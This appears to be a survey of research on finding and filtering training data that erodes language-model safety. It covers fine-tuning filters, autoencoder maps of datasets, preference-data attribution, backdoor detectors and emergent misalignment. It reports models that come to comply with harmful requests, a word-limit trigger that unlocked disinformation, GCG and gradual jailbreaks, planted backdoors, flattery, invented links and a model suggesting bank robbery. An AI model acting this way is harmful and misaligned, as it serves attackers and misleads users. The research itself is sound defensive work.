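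With this score, the top and bottom 100 examples led to compliance rates of 66.5% and 3.8% on Alpaca, and 53.3% and 17.5% on Dolly. He and colleagues suspect that measuring only similarity to harmful examples misses other factors that affect safety. The subtraction probably helps partly because both reference sets contain the same requests, so it can cancel much of what they share, such as the subject, and leave the difference between complying and refusing.

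### Taking representations from the right layer

Computing gradients is slow, so later researchers returned to representations and chose more carefully where in the network to take them. In *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (LARF), Li, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for the layer that most affects refusals. They scaled each layer's weights up or down by 10% or 20% and counted how often the model refused harmless requests that models sometimes refuse by mistake. In Llama 3 8B, the 13th layer had the largest effect. LARF then scores a training example by the cosine similarity between its representation in that layer and the average representation of compliant answers, minus its similarity to the average representation of refusals.

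They tested LARF by fine-tuning models on the 1,000 examples it ranked as riskiest. When Llama 3.1 was fine-tuned on such examples from the Alpaca dataset, its compliance with HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, rose from 3.5% to 39.0%. Compliance rose to 18.5% with 1,000 random examples, and to only 12.5% with 1,000 chosen by He and colleagues' gradient method. LARF beat or matched the competing methods in 16 of 18 comparisons.

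Fine-tuning on the riskiest examples alone exaggerates their effect, because other data normally dilute them. Removing them is a more realistic test, and the gains were smaller. One measure was compliance on DirectHarm4, a set of requests chosen because fine-tuned models often fail on them. For Llama 3 fine-tuned on code, compliance was 22% when the removed examples were chosen by LARF and 28% when they were chosen at random. With medical or maths data, the difference was less than one percentage point. Accuracy on the fine-tuning tasks stayed the same or rose slightly.

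### A direction for compliance

Two groups published filters called DataShield in 2026. In the *DataShield* paper on benign instruction fine-tuning, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) first examined how this fine-tuning changes Llama 3's internal representations. The representations still clearly separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but those of harmful requests had moved towards compliance. They concluded that the model could still recognise harm but had become more willing to comply in general.

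Their filter measures this tendency directly. They took 100 harmful requests, each with a compliant answer and a refusal, and subtracted the average representation of the refusals from that of the compliant answers. The result, v, is a direction that stands for compliance. The risk score of a training example is

(h_training − h_own) · v,

where h_training is the average representation of the training answer and h_own is that of the answer the model would have given by itself. A high score means that the training answer is more compliant than the model's own. Generating an answer to every request would be slow, so they replace h_own with the representation at the end of the request. They use the layer where compliant answers and refusals are easiest to tell apart.

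They then removed the riskiest 20% of examples from samples of 10,000 and fine-tuned on the rest. The table shows compliance rates on DirectHarm4, in percent.

| Model and dataset | Before fine-tuning | No filter | LARF | DataShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, Alpaca | 12.8 | 23.8 | 15.0 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3, Dolly | 12.8 | 79.0 | 62.5 | 60.0 |
| Llama 3.1, Alpaca | 11.0 | 61.8 | 39.5 | 32.5 |
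| Llama 3.1, Dolly | 11.0 | 80.5 | 50.3 | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 9.5 | 61.8 | 34.8 | 26.8 |
| Qwen2.5, Dolly | 9.5 | 78.5 | 52.3 | 51.3 |

DataShield did best in every row, but on Dolly its lead over LARF was small, and the models still complied with about half or more of the requests. Much of the damage must therefore come from the 80% of examples the filter kept. The comparison lacks a model trained after random removal, which would show how much of the gain comes from training on less data. On all three of the paper's benchmarks, the unfiltered Qwen2.5 results on Dolly are identical to the Llama 3 results after filtering with He and colleagues' method, which suggests a copying error.

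Zhang and colleagues also tried Llama Guard, a model that detects openly harmful content. With Llama 3 and Dolly, fine-tuning on the 1,000 examples it rated most harmful led to 82.5% compliance, and fine-tuning on the 1,000 it rated least harmful led to 66.8%. Both were far above the 37% for random examples. The corresponding figures for DataShield were 91.0% and 2.0%, so it was much better at recognising safe data. Llama Guard's success may be partly because Dolly isn't entirely harmless. One of the examples that DataShield ranked as risky explains how to fake a fever to stay home from school.

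### Combining several models

LARF and Zhang and colleagues' filter each summarize compliance as one or two average representations from one model. The other *DataShield* paper, on risky data across models (Wu, Qi and colleagues, 2026), uses subspaces instead and combines the scores of three models: Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. For each model, the 16 main directions in the representations of 100 compliant answers define one subspace, and the 16 main directions for 100 refusals define another.

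For a representation h and a matrix U whose columns are the 16 directions, the share of h that lies in the subspace is

‖Uᵀh‖² / ‖h‖².

If 40% of an example's squared length lies in the unsafe subspace and 35% in the safe one, its score is 0.05. The three models have separate spaces, so DataShield computes a score in each and averages them. The average score on Alpaca was 0.032, and the riskiest 20% of examples scored at least 0.047. The scores are spread continuously, so the 20% cutoff the researchers chose doesn't mark a natural boundary between risky and safe data.

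They tested the filter on four models that were not used in the scoring. The table shows percent compliance on HarmBench after fine-tuning on Alpaca. Each filter removed 20% of the examples.

| Model | No filter | Random removal | LARF | DataShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 medium | 76.0 | 70.2 | 34.1 | 23.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 39.0 | 36.8 | 26.2 | 14.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 51.3 | 49.2 | 30.1 | 23.8 |
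| Gemma 3 12B | 31.1 | 29.3 | 19.8 | 11.5 |

These are large gains over random removal. Part of DataShield's lead over LARF arises because LARF normally scores the data with the model that will be fine-tuned, but could not do so in this comparison. When Wu and colleagues allowed this on Dolly, LARF's rate for Phi-3 fell from 35.6% to 26.3%, close to DataShield's 25.2%. On the other three models, DataShield still led by more than nine points.

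Their experiments also support using refusals as references. When the filter used only the unsafe subspace, Qwen3 trained on the filtered Dolly data complied with 37.8% of the requests in HEx-PHI, another set of harmful requests, compared with 34.6% without any filter. Using both subspaces lowered the rate to 7.6%.

A variant of DataShield keeps every example but excludes the riskiest 20% of answer segments from the training loss. Compliance averaged 14.9% across all the main tests with this variant, compared with 15.1% when whole examples were removed. It's hard to tell what the variant detects. For example, in a list of partners at a venture capital firm, it excluded the word "partners" and the surnames Weiss and Krishnan, among others.

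### SafeTulu

Alpaca and Dolly are small by current standards. In October 2026, Reddy and colleagues applied gradient similarity to all 939,343 examples in Tulu and released SafeTulu, a version without the 20% that most resembled unsafe answers. Their method, SimpleLoRIF, compresses the gradients to make this feasible.

As in LoRIF, two short lists of numbers, u and v, stand in for each layer's gradient table, so that the entry in row i and column j is about u_i × v_j. The similarity between a training example and a reference example is

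Σ (u · u′)(v · v′),

summed over the layers. Suppose that in one layer, a training example has u = (1, 2) and v = (3, 1), and a reference has u′ = (2, 0) and v′ = (1, 1). Written out, the training example's table has rows (3, 1) and (6, 2), and the reference's has rows (2, 2) and (0, 0). Multiplying matching entries and adding them gives 6 + 2 = 8. The short lists give the same result, 2 × 4 = 8, with less storage and computation.

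The researchers chose the network's last four blocks of layers by testing how well gradient similarity predicted which maths problems a model would newly solve after training. Four blocks gave an AUROC of 0.684, two gave 0.65, and more than four added little. An AUROC of 0.684 is a modest signal for judging any one example, but it may be enough for choosing which fifth of a dataset to remove.

The researchers used 43,469 unsafe answers from SafeRLHF as references, grouped them into clusters, and compared each Tulu example with the cluster averages. Unlike the other filters, this one uses no safe references. They computed all the gradients with a small model, Qwen 3 0.6B.

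They then fine-tuned larger models on SafeTulu and tested them with GCG, an automated attack that adds text to a harmful request to make a model comply. For comparison, they also removed 20% of Tulu in three other ways: at random, using He and colleagues' gradient score, and using a language model that judged how unsafe each example looked. The table gives the attack's success rate in percent, averaged over three training runs.

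| Model | All of Tulu | Random removal | Language-model judge | He and colleagues' score | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 46.3 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 35.3 | 30.3 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 49.0 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 9.3 | 7.0 |

SafeTulu had the lowest rate on all four models. Its advantage was clear on the small models but only 1.7 points over the judge on the largest one. It also did best against ActorBreaker, which approaches a harmful goal gradually over a conversation, but the improvements were smaller, at three to seven points. Many attacks still succeeded, so filtering the data is at best a partial defence.

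Training on SafeTulu instead of all of Tulu lowered no score by more than one point on six tests of knowledge, instruction following, code, maths and medicine. Qwen's scores rose on all six, but some of this may be luck, because its scores after training on all of Tulu varied a lot between runs. The models' tendency to refuse harmless requests changed little and fell in three of the four, so SafeTulu didn't make them safer by making them refuse everything.

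### Was the judge a fair comparison?

The judge, Qwen 3 8B, scored each example from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe), and the filter broke ties at the cutoff at random. In seven parts of Tulu, including those on maths, code and science, the filter removed nearly the same share of examples, between 15.4% and 15.7%. Reddy and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge's scores depend only on surface content. A simpler explanation is that most examples in these parts scored 0 and the filter picked among them at random. In that case, only about 5% of the dataset would have scored above 0, and most of the 20% that the filter removed would have been chosen at random.

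The results for different amounts of removal fit this explanation. These are GCG success rates for Llama 3.2 1B, in percent:

| Share removed | Judge | Gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0 | 38.0 |
| 5% | 36.3 | 35.0 |
| 10% | 35.0 | 33.7 |
| 20% | 39.0 | 30.3 |
| 40% | 43.0 | 39.0 |

At 5% and 10%, the two filters differ by less than the variation between training runs. The gradient filter does better at 20%, where it still finds examples worth removing after the judge has run out of them. At their best settings, the gradient filter gives 30.3% and the judge gives 35.0%, a smaller gap than at 20%.

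Gradient filtering lost its benefit at the 40% setting, possibly because it also removes data that teach safety. Even at the 20% setting, it removed about 40% of WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, two parts of Tulu that include refusals of harmful requests. One removed example was a plain refusal to help someone share illegal pornography. Without safe references, a refusal may score highly just because it concerns the same subject as the unsafe references. Reddy and colleagues didn't test whether adding refusals to SimpleLoRIF's references would prevent this.

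### What the risky examples have in common

Reddy and colleagues compared the examples the filter removed with those it kept. Among maths examples that use code, error messages from failed programs were 1.71 times as common in the removed data. The filter also tended to remove simple programming tasks and arithmetic word problems, and to keep algebra and longer modelling problems. They suggest that direct answers may teach a general habit of immediate compliance. They call these patterns "suggestive rather than established" because they haven't tested them individually, for instance by removing only the examples with error messages and measuring whether safety improves.

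Other studies found different patterns. Zhang and colleagues' risky examples from Dolly tended to have long answers to open-ended questions, while the safe ones were often classification or questions about a given text. The risky examples in the study by He and colleagues tended to be lists and maths. But maths is not always risky. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned four models on MathInstruct, a large maths collection, with a random 20% removed, and the models complied with only 3% to 8% of HarmBench requests. Developers therefore can't rely on a simple rule such as removing all lists or all maths.

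### Does a ranking work for other models?

A filter is much more useful if one model can score the data for many others. The 100 Alpaca examples that He and colleagues chose using Llama 2 7B's representations also weakened the safety of three other models more than random examples did. Llama 3 8B's compliance was 57.0% after training on the chosen examples, compared with 25.9% after training on random ones. The gap was smaller for Gemma 7B, at 49.3% compared with 34.2%. SafeTulu provides stronger evidence for filtering, since filtering data with gradients from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model improved the safety of Llama and Olmo models up to 13 times its size. However, transfer failed in one direction when Reddy and colleagues tried a harder problem involving insecure code.

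Wu and colleagues compared the rankings produced by four scoring models. On average, two models shared about two-thirds of their riskiest 20% of examples on Alpaca and about 59% on Dolly, compared with the 20% expected by chance. But the correlation between their full rankings was only 0.08 on Alpaca and 0.22 on Dolly. The rankings hardly match beyond the riskiest examples, which is a reason to average several models and to be cautious about removing much more than 20% of the data.

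### Dependence on the reference examples

The choice of references can matter as much as the choice of model. When He and colleagues replaced their ten reference examples about illegal activities with ten of hate speech, the compliance rate after training on the top 100 Alpaca examples fell from 66.5% to 40.2%. In a separate test with five references instead of ten, it fell from 54.8% to 17.1%. The lower rates mean the ranking missed more of the damaging examples.

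Later filters use at least 100 references, which should make them less sensitive to a few unlucky choices, but researchers must still decide which kinds of harm to include. The references in all these studies represent compliance with harmful requests. Reddy and colleagues suggest using flattering answers as references to find data that encourage flattery, but they haven't tested this, and their only reference set was SafeRLHF.

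## Can a map reveal unwanted behaviour that nobody was looking for?

A filter such as SafeTulu's compares training data with known unsafe answers, so it can find only harms that a developer already suspects. To discover an unexpected behaviour, an auditor needs a map that groups examples by how they change a model's behaviour. Ordinary text representations rarely do this, because they mainly group texts by topic.

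### Why texts group by topic

Text encoders usually learn to place texts with similar meanings close together. A polite recipe for onion soup and a sarcastic one will probably be closer to each other than the sarcastic recipe is to a sarcastic film review. This is useful for search, but someone checking whether a dataset teaches a model sarcasm would want the two sarcastic texts to be closer together.

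Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, showed the problem on 1,000 solutions to GSM8K maths problems. An ordinary encoder produced one cluster about time and distance, one about money and one about counting objects. They then instructed a different encoder, one that accepts instructions, to represent each solution's style of step-by-step reasoning, but it produced almost the same three clusters.

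Searches using ordinary representations had the same weakness. A search for "model stuck in repetitive loop" returned a text about repetitive loops, while the researchers' own method returned a text that kept repeating the same French phrase.

### Building a map from readable features

Their method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a representation as a few active features out of many. As a language model reads a text, each layer computes a list of numbers, x, for every token. The autoencoder turns x into a longer list, a, and then tries to rebuild x from it:

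a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec.

The W's and b's are numbers the autoencoder learns, and σ is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Training brings x̂ close to x while keeping most entries of a at zero. Each entry of a is a feature, and many features respond to one recognisable thing. To describe a feature, a language model compares ten phrases that activate it with ten that don't, and writes a label such as "mentions of dogs".

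Jiang and colleagues used an autoencoder with 65,536 features, trained on the 50th layer of Llama 3.3 70B. Llama is the "reader model", which only processes existing texts, so the texts can come from people or any other model. A text's score for each feature is that feature's highest activation on any token in the text. If a "mentions of dogs" feature has activations of 0, 5 and 2 on the words "My dog barked", the text scores 5 for that feature. For many purposes, the researchers record only whether each feature is present.

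Because the features have descriptions, an auditor can choose which ones shape the map. For the maths solutions, the researchers kept the 500 features whose descriptions best matched "step by step reasoning". The solutions now clustered by how people had written them. Those in one cluster used "First" and "Then", those in another explained their steps with "so" and "since", and those in the third went straight to the calculations.

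These groups were less distinct than the topics. A language model that saw only the cluster descriptions matched 75%, 55% and 73% of the solutions to the right cluster, compared with 42%, 94% and 98% for the ordinary encoder's clusters.

### Finding strange pairs of features

Readable features also let a program search for things that oddly occur together. Jiang and colleagues score each pair of features by normalised pointwise mutual information:

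log[P(both) / (P(first) × P(second))] / −log P(both).

The score is 1 if the features always occur together and 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose that out of 1,000 texts, 4 are in Croatian and 8 are full of emojis, including all 4 Croatian ones. If the features were unrelated, an average of 0.032 texts would have both. The actual number, 4, is 125 times as high, and the score is 0.87.

Many high-scoring pairs are obvious, such as "dog" and "pet". The program therefore compares the two descriptions in each pair using an ordinary text encoder and discards the pair if the descriptions are similar. In one test, the researchers kept pairs that scored above 0.6 and whose descriptions had a similarity below 0.2.

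To test this, researchers hid ten unusual texts among 990 from the Pile, a large text collection. Some were in Croatian with many emojis, some explained baseball rules in slang, and some gave conservative economic opinions in an academic tone. The method recovered these combinations. A language model that read the same texts found them only some of the time, and its answers changed when the researchers shuffled the texts. They mostly used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model from 2025, so a current model might be more reliable.

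The score works best for rare features that nearly always occur together. Suppose one feature appears in half of all prompts and another in half of all answers, and they occur together in 30% of examples instead of the 25% expected by chance. That pair scores only 0.15, even though the combination appears in almost a third of the training data.

### "I hope it is correct"

Jiang and colleagues then applied the method to 10,000 examples from the supervised data used to train Tulu 3, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. They looked for features of prompts that tended to occur with particular features of answers, and found that maths, lists and LaTeX (a notation for typesetting formulas) in prompts tended to occur with "hope" in answers. A language model searching the same data had not found this link.

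In the examples, many answers to maths prompts contained the phrase "I hope it is correct", which explained the link. Tulu's developers had included this phrase in the formatting instructions for the model that wrote these answers. It is unclear whether they also wanted Tulu 3 to learn it.

To find out what Tulu 3 had learned, the researchers compared different parts of the data and listed five prompt features that might trigger the phrase. They wrote new prompts with different combinations of these features and collected Tulu 3's answers. It tended to use the phrase when a problem had several parts and involved a character. It even did so on some coding prompts, where the phrase had no obvious place. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which was fine-tuned differently from the same base model, never used it.

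The phrase is harmless, but Tulu 3 had learned a shortcut feature and responded partly to the form of the problem instead of only to its subject. Nobody had suspected this before the audit. But the program supplied only a strange pair of features, and people had to read the examples, think of possible triggers and test them.

### Describing the data in words

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studied the same data without an autoencoder. A language model wrote ten short descriptions of every prompt, such as "uses formal vocabulary", and ten of every answer. A text encoder gave each description a position on the map, and k-means sorted the prompt descriptions into 25,000 clusters. This avoids the topic problem because a prompt's tone has its own description, and so its own position.

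The tool TURF starts from a bad answer. It picks out the description that best captures what is wrong with the answer and finds the 1,000 most similar answer descriptions in the training data. It then counts how often each cluster of prompt descriptions occurs among the examples those answer descriptions came from. The likely trigger is the feature of the failing prompt whose cluster has the highest count.

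Tulu 3 sometimes wrote unrequested code when a prompt used elaborate language. TURF linked this to very formal vocabulary, with a count of 831 out of 1,000. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset. Tulu 3's responses also sometimes included the false claim that its developer, Ai2, had made other companies' models. The count for this behaviour was only 212, but just 220 of the 940,000 training prompts train Tulu 3 to identify its developer.

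A high count can mislead because a feature that is common throughout the data will also be common among the 1,000 examples. Murray and colleagues therefore tested one explanation by retraining. About 250 training prompts assume a false claim about an invention, such as by asking when James Watt invented the airplane, and the answers correctly reject the claim. Tulu 3 had learned to also reject true claims in the same format, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Either removing the 250 examples or adding questions about true inventions made this error less common. The retrained models still rejected more than 90% of the false claims.

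A search for wrong labels would have found none in the 250 examples, because every answer was right. The problem was what the dataset lacked, as it is when every cow in a dataset stands on grass.

Such faults can also distort test scores. In one of Tulu's maths datasets, 23% of prompts contain LaTeX, compared with 0.07% in the others, and 65% of the answers use a Python library that Tulu 3 can't run. When the researchers added LaTeX to maths questions without changing their meaning, Tulu 3 used the library 50% more often, made up the output and got more answers wrong.

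TURF needs a bad answer to start from, and a companion tool called SURF searches for one. A person chooses a type of failure, such as contradicting the user for no reason. A language model then writes hundreds of prompts from random combinations of descriptions, and a judge scores the answers for that failure. The next round favours the descriptions that led to high scores. Of the 75 prompts this search selected for Tulu 3, 85% led the model to contradict the user needlessly. The rate can't be applied to ordinary use, because the search selects prompts that cause the failure. Since a person chooses the type of failure, SURF is better at finding unexpected triggers than unexpected behaviours.

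### Harmful answers triggered by a word limit

Preference data allow a more direct approach, because each pair contains an answer to imitate and one to avoid. Xiao and Aranguri (2026) use this approach in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from Goodfire, a company that builds tools for interpreting neural networks. They represent each pair by subtracting the rejected answer's representation from the chosen answer's. If the chosen answer is at (3, 1) and the rejected one is at (1, 2), the pair is at (2, −1). Reversing the label moves the pair to (−2, 1), in the opposite direction. This map therefore shows reversed labels, which a map of the texts does not.

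They studied Olmo 2 7B before and after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They represented each change in behaviour the same way, by subtracting the earlier model's answer to a test prompt from the later model's. A training pair that points in the same direction as a change may have helped cause it.

The researchers then compared random training pairs with random prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and clustered both. Some clusters reflected formatting changes or longer greetings. Two contained harmful requests that the model had refused before DPO and complied with afterwards. The training pairs linked to one of these clusters favoured compliance, while those linked to the other favoured refusal.

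The researchers had already found a more specific fault by noticing an odd type of prompt in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Both versions of Olmo refused every time they were asked for a message spreading false information about a competitor. When the researchers added "(no more than 50 words)", the earlier version still refused, but the later one complied 95% of the time. Xiao and Aranguri don't claim that clustering alone would have rediscovered this trigger.

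To trace it, they collected 150 prompts that caused the same change and averaged the differences between the two models' answers. They ranked all 378,000 training pairs by cosine similarity to this average, changed the data and repeated the preference training. The table shows how much less often harmful answers occurred on 120 other prompts of this type.

| Change to the training data | Fall in harmful answers |
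|---|---|
| Remove the top 30,000 pairs | 63% |
| Switch the labels of the top 30,000 pairs | 78% |
| Remove every pair with an answer from any of four models | 84% |

The last method works because 20 language models wrote the answers in the dataset. If each wrote the same number, removing four models would discard about 37% of the pairs, far more than the 8% removed in the first row. The researchers tried four rankings, and each produced a different set of four models to remove, so it is hard to know which models were responsible.

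With 30,000 pairs, the ranking worked better than a gradient method or a language-model judge. It cost about $30, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the judge. But both alternatives did better than the ranking when the researchers removed the smallest number of pairs.

### Were those labels wrong?

Xiao and Aranguri suggest that the success of switching labels is evidence of systematic mislabeling. But switching would reduce harmful answers even if every label were right, because it turns 30,000 examples that favour compliance into examples that favour refusal.

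The top-ranked pairs are also debatable. In one, the chosen answer is a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, and in another it is crude comedy about a real American football player. The rejected answer in both is a refusal. GPT-4o had graded the answers against a set of criteria, and the highest-scoring answer became the chosen one. The labels may therefore accurately reflect those criteria and still conflict with the safety rules the developers wanted.

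Some of the lowest-ranked labels look at least as doubtful as the top-ranked ones. In one pair, the chosen answer refuses to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television programme, and the rejected answer writes it. A developer who switched only the top-ranked labels would leave such mistakes in place and might make the model too cautious. Removing pairs and switching them both slightly increased refusals of harmless requests, and switching also slightly lowered maths scores.

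The ranking therefore found data that taught an unwanted behaviour, which is not quite the same as finding label errors. To estimate how many labels are wrong, people would have to review a random sample of the 30,000 pairs against a written policy.

Estimates of wrong labels in other safety data have a similar weakness. *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, a study of 11 datasets for training harmless language models, used an algorithm to estimate an average error rate of 6.16%. Many of these labels classify a single text as harmful or not, so the figure isn't comparable with estimates of how many preference labels are reversed. One of the datasets was SafeRLHF, which supplied the unsafe references for SafeTulu. If some of its safe answers are labeled "unsafe", that filter could remove good data.

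### Predicting what preference training will teach

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used readable features to study the differences between chosen and rejected answers in Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs that Ai2 used for its Olmo 3 models. They ran the pairs through Llama 3.1 8B after supervised fine-tuning, the same model they were about to train on them. They grouped features that tend to occur together, because one behaviour can be spread over many narrow features.

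The more successful method first groups pairs by the features in either answer, ignoring which answer was chosen. A group might contain all the pairs in which at least one answer is a refusal. For each feature, a pair then gets +1 if only the chosen answer has it, −1 if only the rejected answer does, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that in a group of 100 pairs about weapons, a refusal feature appears only in the chosen answer in 20 pairs and only in the rejected answer in 60. The average is (20 − 60)/100 = −0.4. If the average is +0.1 in the rest of the data, the difference is −0.5, which predicts that training will make the model refuse less often on this subject. The researchers subtract the average for the rest of the data because chosen answers may be longer and so contain more of almost every feature. They also repeat the calculation on two halves of the data and drop any result whose sign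 changes.

A second method groups the features of prompts and compares the chosen and rejected answers for each kind of prompt. This can distinguish a dataset that rewards refusing dangerous requests from one that rewards refusing ordinary requests for advice.

The researchers then trained the model with DPO and measured which features became more or less common in its answers. The answer-based method explained 90% of the variation in these changes (R² = 0.9), and the prompt-based method explained 58%. The test prompts came from Dolci, so it is less clear how well the predictions hold for other prompts. The groups of prompts often made up only about 0.1% of the data, or roughly 260 pairs.

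The maps exposed several behaviours that ordinary tests could easily miss. Many pairs rewarded answers to harmful requests presented as fiction, and the trained model did worse on standard safety tests. It also included more web links in answers about sensitive subjects, and nearly all the links the researchers checked were invented.

Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, which presents the work as part of a commercial product, describes two stranger cases. In the first, general tests of flattery showed almost no change, but the model had begun to praise users who sent it nonsensical theories of physics. In the second, a cluster of the data had chosen answers that told stories in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, killing the fish, while the rejected answers declined to tell them. After training, the model wrote such stories enthusiastically.

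Hardly anyone would think to write a test for dying fish, so this finding is good evidence that a map can reveal behaviour nobody was looking for. The researchers could test the effect of each part of the training because Ai2 had released Olmo's data and intermediate models.

### Finding a behaviour is easier than removing it

Bhalla and colleagues tried four ways of keeping a model from learning an unwanted behaviour:

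- They removed the examples or words that taught it.
- They added a prompt during training that asked for the behaviour, so that the model would link it to that prompt.
- They shifted the model's representations during training.
- They replaced the reward r with r − λs, where s measures how strongly an answer shows the behaviour and λ sets the size of the penalty.

On four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, changing the reward was the most consistent way to increase refusals of harmful requests while keeping much of the improvement in general ability.

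Narrow behaviours were harder to remove. The best method reduced the physics flattery, the odd stories and the invented links on average. The reduction was statistically reliable only for the links, which still remained more common than before DPO. Removing story examples from the preference data did not stop the stories, possibly because the earlier supervised data contained many more such examples. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports other experiments in which removing flagged data often did no better than removing data at random.

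Related behaviours also changed together. When the researchers tried to reduce only bold text, for example, the model tended to use fewer tables and emojis as well. Methods based on autoencoder features had fewer of these side effects but reduced the targeted behaviour less.

In a controlled test, researchers rewrote 5% of the training examples to mention goblins, and the model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers. All four methods reduced these mentions. The researchers had already built a goblin detector from separate examples, so the experiment is better evidence for removing a known behaviour than for discovering an unknown one.

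A pattern in the training data doesn't always change the model. *Watch the Weights* (2025), which looks for learned behaviours in a model's weights, found political content in 1.7% to 3.7% of sampled Olmo training data but no corresponding direction in the weights. Predictions from a map about what a model will learn therefore need checking against the trained model.

### What the features leave out

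An autoencoder can reveal only what it has learned to represent. Jiang and colleagues had descriptions for 61,521 of their autoencoder's 65,536 features. They suggest the rest may be missing because Goodfire, which made the autoencoder, had removed many harmful features. Someone using it to audit safety data could therefore miss the harmful content they most need to find. The autoencoder was trained on chatbot conversations, and it worked better for searching similar texts than for searching scientific abstracts or short stories.

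Features can also miss examples they should cover. In a problem called feature absorption, a general feature stays inactive where a more specific one is active. For example, an "animals" feature might not activate on texts about dogs because a "mentions of dogs" feature activates instead. An auditor who used the "animals" feature to count texts about animals would then undercount them.

The descriptions are another weak point, since a language model writes them from a handful of phrases. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) asked five doctoral students to use such features to study a news classifier. Some features had no clear meaning, or didn't respond as expected when the students typed in their own examples. The students saw only short snippets of each article, so when the classifier and the label disagreed, they sometimes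 couldn't tell which was wrong, and they asked to see whole articles.

Finally, an auditor could have many pairs of features to examine. The 61,521 described features form about 1.9 billion pairs, so even if only one in a million passed both of Jiang and colleagues' tests, about 1,900 would remain. Most of those might be as harmless as the link that Jiang and colleagues found in the Pile between biographies and category lists, which came from Wikipedia pages.

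## Which harmful training data does a map miss?

The searches described so far work when harmful examples resemble a known harm or share an unusual feature. They can miss answers that look ordinary but still teach bad behaviour, and harm that builds up from thousands of examples that each contribute a little. A dataset can also harm one model and leave another unchanged.

### What older poisoning detectors assume

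Security researchers were looking for harmful training data well before chat models became popular. They worried mostly about backdoors. To plant one, an attacker might take photographs of stop signs with a sticker on them, label them "speed limit", and add them to a training set. The trained network recognises ordinary stop signs but mistakes any stop sign with the sticker for a speed limit sign. Normal testing misses the fault because the test photographs don't have the sticker.

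In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) train a network on the suspect data and take each example's representation from the last hidden layer. They then use k-means to split the examples with each label into two clusters. The network uses different features to label a real speed limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker as "speed limit", so the two tend to fall into different clusters. In the researchers' tests, the two clusters were roughly equal in size when the data were clean, while poisoned examples formed a smaller cluster.

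Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, instead score each example. For each label, they find the direction in which the representations vary most. An example's score is its squared distance from the average along that direction. Suppose 19 real speed limit signs are at position 0 along it and one altered stop sign is at 10. The average is 0.5, so the real signs each score 0.25 and the altered one scores 90.25. On CIFAR-10, adding 250 altered photographs to 5,000 correct ones was enough to plant a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining brought the error rate on altered test photographs to within one percentage point of a clean network's.

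Tran and colleagues prove that their method works if the squared distance between the average bad example and the average good one is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the share of bad examples and σ² is the largest variance of either group in any direction. With 5% bad examples, the averages must be about 11σ apart to meet this condition, and with 1%, about 24σ. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may also work with smaller gaps. Still, rare bad examples are harder to find, and Reddy and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that the number of examples needed to poison a language model stays nearly constant as datasets grow, which means the share needed shrinks.

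Both methods assume that the bad examples share a label and form a group separate from a majority of good examples. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) describes a version for models of code, which still computes the scores one label at a time. Reddy and colleagues point out that fine-tuning data can cause harm without a shared label or a trigger such as the sticker. If every example in a dataset has the same flaw, there is no good majority to compare the bad examples with.

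### Insecure code and bad advice

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned models on programming requests paired with code containing security flaws nobody had asked for. The models began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. It did not appear when the code was secure, or when the insecure code was presented as educational.

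Insecure code had a different effect when it was written for educational purposes, so someone who inspects only the answers can find a security flaw but can't tell from it whether the example will make a model malicious.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect with wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law, car maintenance and maths. For each field, they generated 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. GPT-4o became misaligned after fine-tuning on either kind of wrong answer, but not on the correct ones. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a version trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. The subtly wrong answers, which a reviewer is more likely to miss, caused slightly more misalignment than the obviously wrong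 ones.

The researchers then mixed right and wrong answers, keeping the total at 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, or when 75% of the code was insecure. They caution that these shares are not a lower limit, since much less poisoned data changed models' behaviour in earlier studies.

To explain the effect, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's representations before and after fine-tuning. One feature that became more active responds to toxic speech by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in the fine-tuned versions reduced their misalignment. They suggest that a model learns many such characters from its original training text. In their account, fine-tuning on bad advice makes a malicious character more prominent because such a character would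 give bad advice, and the model also adopts the character's other habits.

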